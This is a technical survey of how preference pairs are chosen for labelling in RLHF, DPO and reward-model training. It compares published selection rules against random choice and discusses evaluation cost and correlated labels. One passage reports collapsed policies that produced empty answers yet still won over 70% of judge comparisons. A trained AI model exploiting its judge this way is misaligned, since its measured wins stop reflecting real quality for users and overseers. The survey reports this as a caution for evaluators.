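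The guarantee for the full algorithm requires strong assumptions. The score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, no pair can be exactly tied, and labellers must give a fresh, independent answer each time they see the same pair. After its last round, the algorithm must collect the labels from all its rounds again, because the proof requires that earlier answers not influence which pairs enter the final estimate. It also needs an initial set of labels whose size depends on how lopsided the most lopsided pair is. For the researchers' test with 100 simulated pairs and 15 features, the algorithm's formula requires more than five million initial labels. They used 75 in a practical version, so the proof supports the principle better than it supports any particular budget.

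In that test, 60 pairs had large gaps and 40 had small ones. The small-gap pairs all differed along the direction of the true weights and one other shared direction. The practical version confirmed more winners than five other rules after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The rule that picked the smallest estimated gap did worst by a wide margin, because it kept choosing the 40 close pairs, whose labels gave little information about the features that mattered for the other 60. A small gap alone is therefore a poor reason to label a pair, even when the goal is to predict winners.

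Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human judgements from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, collecting labels in batches of 50 and averaging the results over 50 runs. It led to better predictions of held-out preferences than all five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early but improved less later. They attribute this to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects, but their formula for it includes predicted probabilities, which depend on those labels.

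They also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. The results again favoured their rule, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero. The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests, because Shen and colleagues tested only the crude version of near-tie selection.

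The rule works poorly on pairs that really are almost tied. If the gap is 0.1 and no other pair shares its features, it takes about 1,600 labels to shrink the uncertainty until two standard deviations fit within the gap. A gap of 0.01 takes 160,000 labels, and the only benefit is to avoid returning a response that is worse by 0.01. If the goal is to predict every winner, these pairs count as much as any other. Disagreement between labellers can also produce a near-tie, which more labels won't remove.

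### Large gaps

The case for large gaps comes from fine-tuning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when it could have written better ones itself. In one experiment, a model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. Training with the preference reversed lowered the number from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs of answers with three headings each left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

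In this experiment the responses differed by only one heading, so a consistent difference was enough. But in larger tests, Geng and colleagues found that the size of the quality gap mattered most once the better response met a fairly low standard.

Melikidze and colleagues built two selection rules on this idea. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, uses 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks, attached to an existing reward model, predicts each response's score. The average of the predictions is the estimate r, and their spread is the uncertainty s. The system sets each score's upper bound at r + c·s and its lower bound at r − c·s, where c is a tuning constant.

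A language model, Qwen 3 235B, labelled all the pairs rather than people. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average counted as the preferred one. On a benchmark with human judgements, its choices matched those judgements 62.7% of the time.

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding good options through comparisons:

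- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities.
- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a plausible score for every response and takes the top one, then repeats the draw to find a different opponent.
- **MaxMinLCB** picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any opponent, then the opponent against which that chance is lowest.

The two new rules look for large gaps instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the top response from one random draw and the bottom response from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest value of

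1 / (1 + e^−(upper bound of A − lower bound of B))

which is the most optimistic estimate of A's chance of winning.

Four simpler rules served as comparisons. One chooses pairs at random. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it needs no labels.

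The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first four benchmarks test mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality, and RewardBench 2 tests the reward model. The score gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair.

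| Rule | Score gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Fine-tuning average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 75.8 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 8.3 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | | +3.9 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 0.9 | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
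| MaxMin | 3.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | +5.5 | +4.7 | +13.0 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 0.3 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

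For fine-tuning, the four rules with the largest score gaps did much better than the rest. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, but without it DRTS still gains 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random choice. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses and paired them with others nearly as good, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

The reward-model results are less clear. Over five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, about the same as the 27.8 from the single random-choice run. On three other sets of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random choice by 2.3 to 3.9 points, while DRTS ranged from 1.2 points worse to 4.0 points better. The fine-tuning advantage was much more reliable, with five-seed averages of 11.4 and 10.1 points.

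The paper's claim of matching other methods with one-sixth of the data also applies to fine-tuning. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 pairs from random choice, the UltraFeedback rule or the dueling-bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but the system still generates 30 responses to every prompt.

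### Three pairs under each rule

In this example, a team can buy one label on any of three pairs. The standard deviation rises with the expected gap because more dissimilar responses usually have a larger expected gap and more uncertainty about it. The near-tie rule uses a width of two standard deviations. For InfoMax and DeltaUCB, c is 1 and the two responses in a pair have independent, equally uncertain scores.

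| | Near-tie | Moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score gap | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance that A wins at the expected gap | 52% | 82% | 98% |
| Fisher information, p(1 − p)·v | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0.04 |
| Zhao and Jun's simpler rule | **1.5** | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | **0.55** | 0.13 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.77 | 0.97 | **0.998** |
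| Knowledge gradient, return the better response | **0.095** | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge gradient, train a penalised policy | 0.010 | **0.030** | 0.004 |

Fisher information favours the moderate pair only because its gap is more uncertain. If that gap's standard deviation were 0.8, the same as the near-tie's, the moderate pair's score would drop to 0.10 and the near-tie would score higher. DeltaUCB doesn't penalize a predictable result, so it chooses the pair with the large gap, whose label would be least surprising. DRTS has no fixed score because it relies on random draws, but it would usually choose that pair too.

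The last two rows use the reward-model knowledge gradient, counting only the benefit for the labelled pair. A rescaled normal curve approximates the logistic curve. The penalised policy has a penalty weight of 1 and equal reference probabilities. Only the near-tie's label can change which of the two responses the team returns, or which label it predicts next for the pair. A penalised policy benefits most from the moderate pair, because a surprising label would shift its probabilities a lot. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the near-tie is better again, at 0.071 against 0.0003.

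### Why large gaps help DPO

The knowledge gradient gives the large-gap pair little or no value under either goal, yet pairs like it produced the best DPO results. DeltaQwen helps explain why, because it had the highest fine-tuning average with no purchased labels, so the benefit must have come from training on the contrast between the responses. The knowledge gradient leaves out this benefit. It measures only what the team would learn from the label, which the team could have predicted without paying for it.

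DPO also starts without what the selection system has learned. DPO's implied score for a response is β·log(π/π₀). At the start, the policy π is identical to its reference copy π₀, so every implied gap is zero and every pair has a predicted outcome of 50%. The ensemble may give A a 98% chance of being better, but the policy doesn't reflect this until DPO trains on the pair. For the policy, a large-gap pair therefore combines an uncertain outcome with very different responses, which gives it high Fisher information.

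Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, reconcile the two kinds of advice in this way. Earlier researchers had recommended pairs with a large gap according to a reward model, and also pairs with a small gap according to the policy. These recommendations can conflict on the same pair, so Huang and colleagues subtract one gap from the other:

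|gap according to the reward model| − |gap implied by the policy|

A pair with a reward-model gap of 4 scores 4 when DPO begins and 0 once the policy has learned the full gap. Fine-tuning on the top 40% of an existing dataset by this score gave better results than selecting by either gap alone. The score requires reward-model scores for both responses, so it's suited to choosing training examples, not to deciding which uncertain pairs to send to labellers.

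Active Preference Learning, a method tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), also combines the two criteria. It shortlists candidates by uncertainty and then picks the pairs with the largest gap implied by the policy.

The advantage of large gaps also depends heavily on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS led random choice by 8.1 points with DPO, but by only 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. The SimPO difference is no larger than the standard deviation they measured between training runs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that ordinary DPO did better with 5,000 large-gap pairs than with 5,000 small-gap ones, but argues that small-gap pairs are useful with a different training method.

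### Label noise and the pool of responses

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label favours the worse response 47.5% of the time at a gap of 0.1, and 1.8% of the time at a gap of 4. In Zhao and Jun's theory, collecting repeated labels for the same pair compensates for this noise. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a DPO run on near-ties would train towards the worse response for almost half the pairs.

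Random noise can't explain the ActiveUltraFeedback results, though, because the judge's fixed scores always gave a pair the same winner. DPO still learned little from near-ties, probably mainly because the responses lacked contrast. Some of the labels may also have reflected quirks of the judge instead of real differences in quality.

Large-gap rules also need a pool that includes bad responses. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the 15 largest models, its average fine-tuning gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. Many teams draw every response from the model they are training, so they will have fewer large gaps to choose from.

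Han and colleagues work with that kind of pool. They also want a better DPO-trained policy, but their design doesn't favour large gaps in quality. It beat common selection heuristics on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, so wanting a better policy is not enough reason to prefer large gaps.

### What the knowledge gradient would choose

When a reward model will be used to pick the best response, the knowledge gradient selects pairs whose labels could change which response is picked for some target prompt. These are often close pairs, but it stops selecting a near-tie once the possible gain in score is negligible, unlike a rule that must predict every winner. When the reward model will be used to train a penalised policy, the knowledge gradient shifts towards pairs with moderate gaps, especially if the penalty is strong and the responses differ in features that many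 prompts share.

For DPO, the calculation should use uncertainty about the scores the policy implies. All expected score gaps start at zero, so the knowledge gradient initially favours pairs whose responses differ most in features relevant to the policy. These pairs may well have large gaps in quality. As the policy learns those differences, labels for these pairs lose value and closer pairs become worth labelling.

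A team that already has a reliable reward model can use it instead of paid labellers to label large-gap pairs, where the winner is obvious. The team can train DPO on those labels and spend the human budget on pairs whose winner the reward model can't determine. None of the three selection papers tested this approach.

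## Do selected pairs beat random pairs?

Selected pairs sometimes beat random pairs. Selection has saved the most labels when the pool is full of near-duplicates and the budget is small. In the broadest test of online DPO, where the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated judges or old labels, so the saving in a live labelling project is still unknown.

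### Information gain and repeated prompts

The entropy-based rule, the obvious one to try first, picks the pair whose label is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the scores. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried it on language-model preferences in 2022 and found no benefit over random choice. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to selecting pairs in batches. The rule scores each pair as if no other pair would be labelled, so if one prompt has several uncertain pairs, it selects them all. In their first batch of 320 pairs, the rule picked some prompts more than ten times.

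Their own method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the highest value of

information gain + w × diversity of the chosen prompts

where w is a tuning weight. The second term measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread in the language model's feature space, so a prompt unlike those already chosen scores well. BAL-PM recalculates this term after every addition to the batch, which is cheap. It recalculates the information gain only when the labels arrive and an ensemble of small networks has been retrained.

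Melo and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts that people had compared for an earlier project. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons, and the researchers revealed the recorded label whenever a rule picked a pair. Averaged over five runs, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict held-out Reddit judgements equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which weren't in the training pool. With 24,000 labels it matched a model trained on the full dataset. Information gain alone again showed no advantage on Reddit, but it did help on the news articles.

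BAL-PM also did much worse when it used total uncertainty instead of reducible uncertainty. Total uncertainty favours pairs on which labellers are evenly split, like the two poems.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller saving in practice. The researchers measured success by log-likelihood, which scores a model higher for giving the preferred response a 90% chance than a 60% chance, although the model would favour the same response either way. They also used another 33,083 labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune settings such as w. A team starting without labels wouldn't have these comparisons, which outnumber the 24,000 that BAL-PM selected.

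### Exploration as labels arrive

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) studied a system that chooses its next questions based on the answers so far. The best version combined double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network, which represents uncertainty much as an ensemble does. It reached high performance with far fewer queries, but the answers came from a simulator rather than people.

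The same selection rule did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues used it to build a training dataset. The two results are compatible, because pairs of good responses help a system search for the best response but give DPO little contrast to learn from.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger gain, matching ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. However, the ordinary version learned offline from a fixed dataset, while the new one updated both the reward model and the language model as labels came in and added a small positive nudge to each training signal. Pair selection may therefore account for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The paper's forecast that a million labels could match a billion is extrapolated from these results.

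### Small and large budgets

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, by two researchers at University College Dublin, examines how the advantage changes as the budget grows from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. It simulates 100 items with known values and measures how closely the estimated values correlate with the true ones, averaging over 100 random seeds. The simulation uses no text, language model or human judge.

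The best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50%. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. The paper describes this difference as an 86% gain in data efficiency. Above about 15,000 comparisons, comparing every item with every other and counting wins did best.

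The 86% figure probably overstates the benefit of selection. The published algorithm fits the Bradley-Terry scores with only 20 small training steps, so the random baseline may not have been fully fitted at low budgets. The paper also reports that Swiss InfoGain used one-ninth of the 4,950 comparisons in a full round robin, which would be 550 comparisons, not 2,500. It is more believable that selection helps most when labels are scarce, as it did in the crowdsourced-ranking tests.

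### A near-tie rule from finance

*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs using the Sharpe ratio, a measure from investing that divides an investment's expected return by the standard deviation of that return. Here the "return" is the size of the DPO training step that a label will cause. The step has one size if the annotator prefers response A and another if they prefer response B, so the rule favours pairs where the two sizes are large on average and close to each other.

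The formula turns out to be simpler than this suggests. Let g be the size of the score gap implied by the policy. An expected result causes a step proportional to 1/(1 + e^g), and a surprising one a step proportional to e^g/(1 + e^g). Everything else about the pair, including how much the two responses differ, cancels out of the ratio. If both results are equally likely, what remains is

(e^g + 1) / (e^g − 1)

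This value falls from 20 at a gap of 0.1 to 2.2 at a gap of 1 and 1.04 at a gap of 4. The rule therefore picks the pairs with the smallest gaps under the policy.

Belakaria and colleagues also tried a weighted version that takes the chance of each result from the policy's predictions. It reduces to 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|, where p is the policy's predicted chance that A wins. This too always falls as the gap grows, so both versions rank every set of pairs in the same order and the predictions can't change the ranking. The researchers found that the two versions performed alike and suggested that the predictions might not be needed.

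The tests used existing human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and from Reddit discussions. At each step the rule picked 64 pairs out of 384. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the responses people had preferred, judging each comparison in both orders. Across six combinations of model and dataset, selection raised the win rate by up to 5% over ordinary DPO, but the usual gain was smaller.

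### Pairs unlike those already labelled

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, look for pairs that would train the model in a new direction. For each pair they calculate q, the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implied scores, and pick the pair with the highest value of

√(qᵀV⁻¹q)

The matrix V adds up the directions covered by earlier choices. The method updates V after each choice, so a near-duplicate in the same batch scores lower. The formula has the same role as the posterior standard deviation of the score gap in the reward-model derivation, but uses gradients instead of fixed features. Unlike Shen and colleagues' Fisher-information rule, it does not depend on how predictable the label is.

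The full gradients would be too large to store, so the researchers compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, which improved results on one dataset and made little difference on the other. They give contradictory reasons for the scaling, writing in one passage that unscaled gradients favour short responses and in another that they favour long ones.

ActiveDPO generally achieved higher average rewards than random choice and two other selection methods across three models and two datasets. In each round, the model being trained wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each method picked 50. The methods had similar results on one of the six combinations of model and dataset. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences with larger models and noisier data.

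A reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final responses. A method that learned the reward model's quirks faster would therefore have scored higher even if people saw no improvement.

One of the competing methods picks pairs of responses whose estimated scores are far apart. It did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random choice with Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that labelling such pairs helps early on, when many of the model's confident predictions are wrong, but helps little later, when the model already gets most of these pairs right.

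### When random choice won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a close relative of that large-gap method. Its rule, Active Preference Learning (APL), has two steps. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, estimated as

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) × [log π(y₁ | x) + … + log π(y_M | x)]

where y₁ to y_M are M responses that the current model has written to prompt x. It keeps the prompts with the highest values, then selects the pairs with the largest score gap implied by the policy. As printed, the formula doesn't divide by the length of the response. Longer responses have lower total probability, so the first step probably favours prompts that call for long answers.

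The experiments used online DPO. At each step, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, APL or random choice selected pairs, an AI judge labelled them, and the model trained on the labelled pairs. The experiments covered four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Every setting was run with three random seeds.

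The judges were DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Beaver, which is trained for safety; Skywork, a strong reward model; and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge also measured each trained model's win rate against its starting version. Counting the average win rates across all three tasks gives the following.

| Judge | Settings | Random choice ahead | APL ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
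| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and the paper describes APL's improvements as negligible. With GPT-5 judges, though, random choice led in all six settings, by 3 to 19 points, and APL was clearly worse in some of them. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random choice reached 85% and APL 66%, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

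APL's larger leads arose because some runs with random choice went badly wrong. Whenever APL was ahead by more than 3 points, the win rates from random choice had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more. The researchers call this kind of failure capability collapse and checked for it with seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B lost 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average under random choice and 0.4 points under APL.

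APL therefore stabilised some fragile models but didn't prevent collapse in general. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 settings under random choice and in three under APL.

The collapsed models also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

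APL was also slow. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. The researchers argue that this makes even a small gain hard to justify. That is true when an AI judge supplies labels for a cent or two each. But if renting the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra time adds about 19 cents per cycle, far less than the $4 or more that a lawyer's label costs.

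The researchers attribute the result to the strength of modern base models. A model that learned a great deal in pretraining may need only a change of style, which almost any sample of its own responses can teach. The current model also writes all the candidates, so even random pairs are relevant to what it does now. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't vary either factor on its own.

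APL's selection rule may also be at fault. APL selects the pairs with the largest implied gap, while the Sharpe-ratio rule, which beat its random baseline, selects those with the smallest. If the label matches the model's implied preference, a pair with an implied gap of 4 produces a DPO step with 2% of the maximum weight, compared with 50% for an exact tie. APL may therefore have used its labels on preferences the model had already learned.

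*Random Is Hard to Beat* acknowledges that it tests only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Its prompts come from two public datasets and exclude coding and long-form reasoning. The result is good evidence against APL in online DPO, but it gives little evidence about choosing pairs for a reward model, where the rules that worked best had a different aim from APL's.

### Why the tests disagree

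| Test | What it trained | Labels | Source of labels | Selection compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Small networks on top of models with 7 to 140 billion parameters | Up to 24,000 | People, replayed | Equal fit with 33% or 68% fewer labels |
| Dublin study | Scores for 100 simulated items | 500 to 20,000 | Simulation | Fewer than 2,500 labels did the work of 17,500 |
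| Belakaria and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with DPO | 28,672 | People, replayed | Win rate up to 5% higher |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, with DPO | 50 per round | Reward model | Generally higher average reward |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with online DPO | 10,000 examples per task | Reward models and GPT-5 | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 settings |

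None of these five tests collected fresh human labels, and neither did the other four, by Dwaracherla and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Melikidze and colleagues.

Replaying old labels preserves real human disagreement, but a selection rule can then choose only among pairs that people have already labelled, and the responses often come from older models. Tests that generate new responses use an AI judge because it can label any pair. Its labels are also more consistent than people's, so each one may carry more information. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* benefited from active selection on robot-control tasks with synthetic labels, but none of its active versions beat random choice on replayed labels from crowdworkers.

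Redundancy in the pool probably explains much of BAL-PM's success. The Reddit pool has about 14,000 distinct prompts, averaging between six and seven pairs each. Random selection keeps picking prompts that have already been used, while BAL-PM picks new ones. A team whose pool has one pair per prompt, with duplicates already removed, has less to gain from BAL-PM.

Random choice can also miss rare preferences. If only one prompt in 1,000 reveals a preference that matters, a random sample of 500 prompts will miss it 61% of the time. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs a case in which drawing prompts uniformly provably leaves a lasting gap between the trained policy and the best one. The proof doesn't show how often real pools resemble this case. The paper's own selection method gave inconsistent results when Lin and colleagues tested it, but they ran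 it in its original form, without letting it generate new responses as the model improved, which put it at a disadvantage.

The measure of success matters too. The clearest savings concern how well a model predicts preferences, and the weakest results concern the policy.

### A fair test

Testing whether selection helps requires a random arm, which is a second model trained in the same way on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. *RLTHF* (2025), which combines AI labels with a few targeted human ones, includes such an arm. Its method raised reward-model accuracy on Anthropic's data from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the data. That rise combines the effect of having any human labels with the effect of choosing them well. In the random arm, people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the difference between the two arms measures the effect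 of selection.

Selected and random pairs should come from the same pool, and the models trained on them should use the same settings. If the selection rule needs labelled data for tuning, those labels should count towards its labelling budget.

The test pairs should be drawn at random from the pairs the model will face, without using the selection rule. Suppose 20% of those pairs are close and the rest are clear, and a rule raises accuracy by 5 points on close pairs but lowers it by 2 on clear ones. Accuracy would rise by 5 points on a test set of only close pairs, but fall by 0.6 points on a random one (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6).

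Several runs are necessary because results vary from one training run to the next. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a real 2-point advantage could easily go undetected. Detecting it reliably would take about 16 runs per arm.

Each of Zhao and Jun's 50 runs used a new random split of the data into training and test pairs. As they point out, every run reused the same recorded labels, so their averages don't show how much the results would change if people judged the pairs again. Measuring that variation in a live test would require buying new labels for each run, which few teams could afford.

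The judge in a policy's final evaluation should also be different from the one that supplied the training labels, and someone should read a sample of the policy's responses. Either precaution could have exposed the empty answers that won 70% of their comparisons.

### What the test costs

Suppose a team normally buys 5,000 training labels and hopes that selecting pairs will let it buy 1,000 fewer. It has trained one reward model on selected pairs and another on random pairs, and wants to know whether their accuracy differs.

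Both models predict the winner of each test pair. If they predict the same winner, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they predict different winners on 10% of pairs, with the first model right on 6% and the second on 4%. The first is then 2 points more accurate. The number of test pairs needed to detect this is

n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²))² / δ²

where d is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right and δ is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, n is about 1,960. The test would therefore use nearly twice as many labels as selection saves.

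| True difference in accuracy | Test pairs if one model is right on 10% | Test pairs if one model is right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 490 | 980 |

The team needs almost the same number of test labels, 1,960, to show that a model trained on the smaller selected set is no more than 2 points worse, if the two models are equally accurate. Saving one fifth of the training labels would offset these test labels only if the team normally bought at least 9,800 training labels. With BAL-PM's saving of one third, the minimum would be about 5,900.

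Testing both models on the same pairs already reduces the number of labels needed. With a separate sample for each model, the team would need about 8,100 labels per model to tell 70% accuracy from 72%.

The team can avoid most of the expense by buying labels only for pairs on which the two models predict different winners. When both predict the same winner, the label can't affect the difference in their measured accuracy. In this example, the team would draw 1,960 random pairs, run both models on them, and need about 196 labels. The result shows which model is more accurate but not how accurate either one is, and the labels are of limited use for testing a third model.

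The test needs more pairs when labellers are unreliable. If people pick the worse response 20% of the time at random, a 2-point advantage in identifying the better response shrinks to 1.2 points in the data. The team then needs about 5,450 pairs, of which people would label 545.

The shortcut can't be used to compare two policies, because they will write different responses to almost every prompt. If people compare the responses directly, detecting a win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 judgements, and detecting 55% takes about 780.

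The random arm is the larger expense. To test the one-fifth saving fairly, the team needs 4,000 selected labels and 5,000 random ones, less any overlap, instead of the 5,000 it would otherwise have bought. It can train the final model on all of them, so the extra labels aren't wasted, but it saves nothing in the first round. The trial pays off only if the result still holds in later rounds.

Selected pairs aren't guaranteed to beat random pairs. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same Gemma-2B model on two different datasets and then trained both versions on the same three sets of preferences. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other.

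## What if human judgements are not independent?

When judgements depend on one another, the calculated value of a label is wrong in a way that depends on the cause. Labels from the same person partly repeat the same information, so the posterior becomes too narrow. A bias that all labellers share makes the posterior concentrate on the wrong answer. The combined labels of two groups with opposite tastes look like a tie, and no set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

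### Forty labels from one person

Suppose one labeller judges 40 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and the team wants to know how often people in general prefer the long one. The labeller's own taste for length affects all 40 labels. If any two of n labels have a correlation of ρ, their average has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance it would have if they were independent. Survey statisticians therefore give such a sample an effective size of

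n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 40 labels from one person carry as much information as 40/4.9, or about eight, independent labels. Even with a thousand more labels from the same person, the effective sample size would stay below 1/ρ, which is 10. If the labeller picks the long answer 24 times out of 40, the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 75% for the whole population, but the interval that accounts for the correlation is 26% to 94%.

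Moderate differences between people are enough to produce a correlation of 0.1, which arises when their rates of choosing the long answer average 50% with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A standard deviation of 5 points gives a correlation of 0.01, but even then 200 labels from one person provide only as much information as about 67 independent labels. Personal habits can vary this much. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic comparisons, individual annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time.

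False confidence changes which labels the team buys. For a score gap with a prior variance of 1 and probit noise of 1, forty independent labels would shrink the variance to about 0.04, while eight would shrink it to 0.16. If the long answer's estimated lead is 0.05, the knowledge gradient is exactly zero at the smaller variance, because no single label could overturn the lead. At the larger variance, a label from a new person is worth 0.035. Asking the same person again is nearly useless, since the forty-first label adds only 0.04 to the effective size.

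The correlation does less harm to estimates of other features. If the longer answer is more accurate in half the pairs and less accurate in the rest, the labeller's taste for length largely cancels out of the estimated weight on accuracy. A selection rule won't create that balance unless its model includes personal tastes.

### A bias that every labeller shares

Hiring more people averages out personal tastes but not a shared bias. Suppose response A is truly better by 0.3, but B is longer and every labeller adds 0.5 to its score for length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they pick B 55% of the time. After 1,000 people each label the pair once, the posterior probability that B is better is typically about 99.9%.

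A team that chose by coin toss would return B half the time and lose 0.15 on average. A team that trusts the labels loses 0.3. The labels therefore have a real value of −0.15, but the knowledge gradient can never be negative, because the formula assumes that labels follow the scores the team cares about. A shared guideline can have the same effect. If the instructions tell everyone to reward citations, more labels only increase the reward model's confidence that citations are good.

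Position bias is the easiest kind to remove, because the team can randomise which response comes first. Suppose the first position adds 0.5 to a response's score. With random order, a response whose underlying score is 1 higher wins 72% of the time, compared with 73% without position bias, so the bias becomes a little extra noise.

The evidence that people have such a bias is mixed. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people picked the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. Three language-model judges favoured the second response, one of them more than 60% of the time. However, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found an order effect in people. Its 94 participants read or heard the two responses one after the other, and rated the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.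 Longer responses also scored higher, especially in text.

The three language-model judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%. Noisy human labels could explain some of the difference, but so could biases that the models share. A team shouldn't count three AI judges as three independent labellers.

Length is harder to deal with than position because it is a property of the response itself. The team could usually detect a length preference of 0.5 with about 130 labels, from different people, on pairs that have the same content at two lengths. The team would still have to decide whether that preference is a bias or a real wish for detail, since both produce the same labels.

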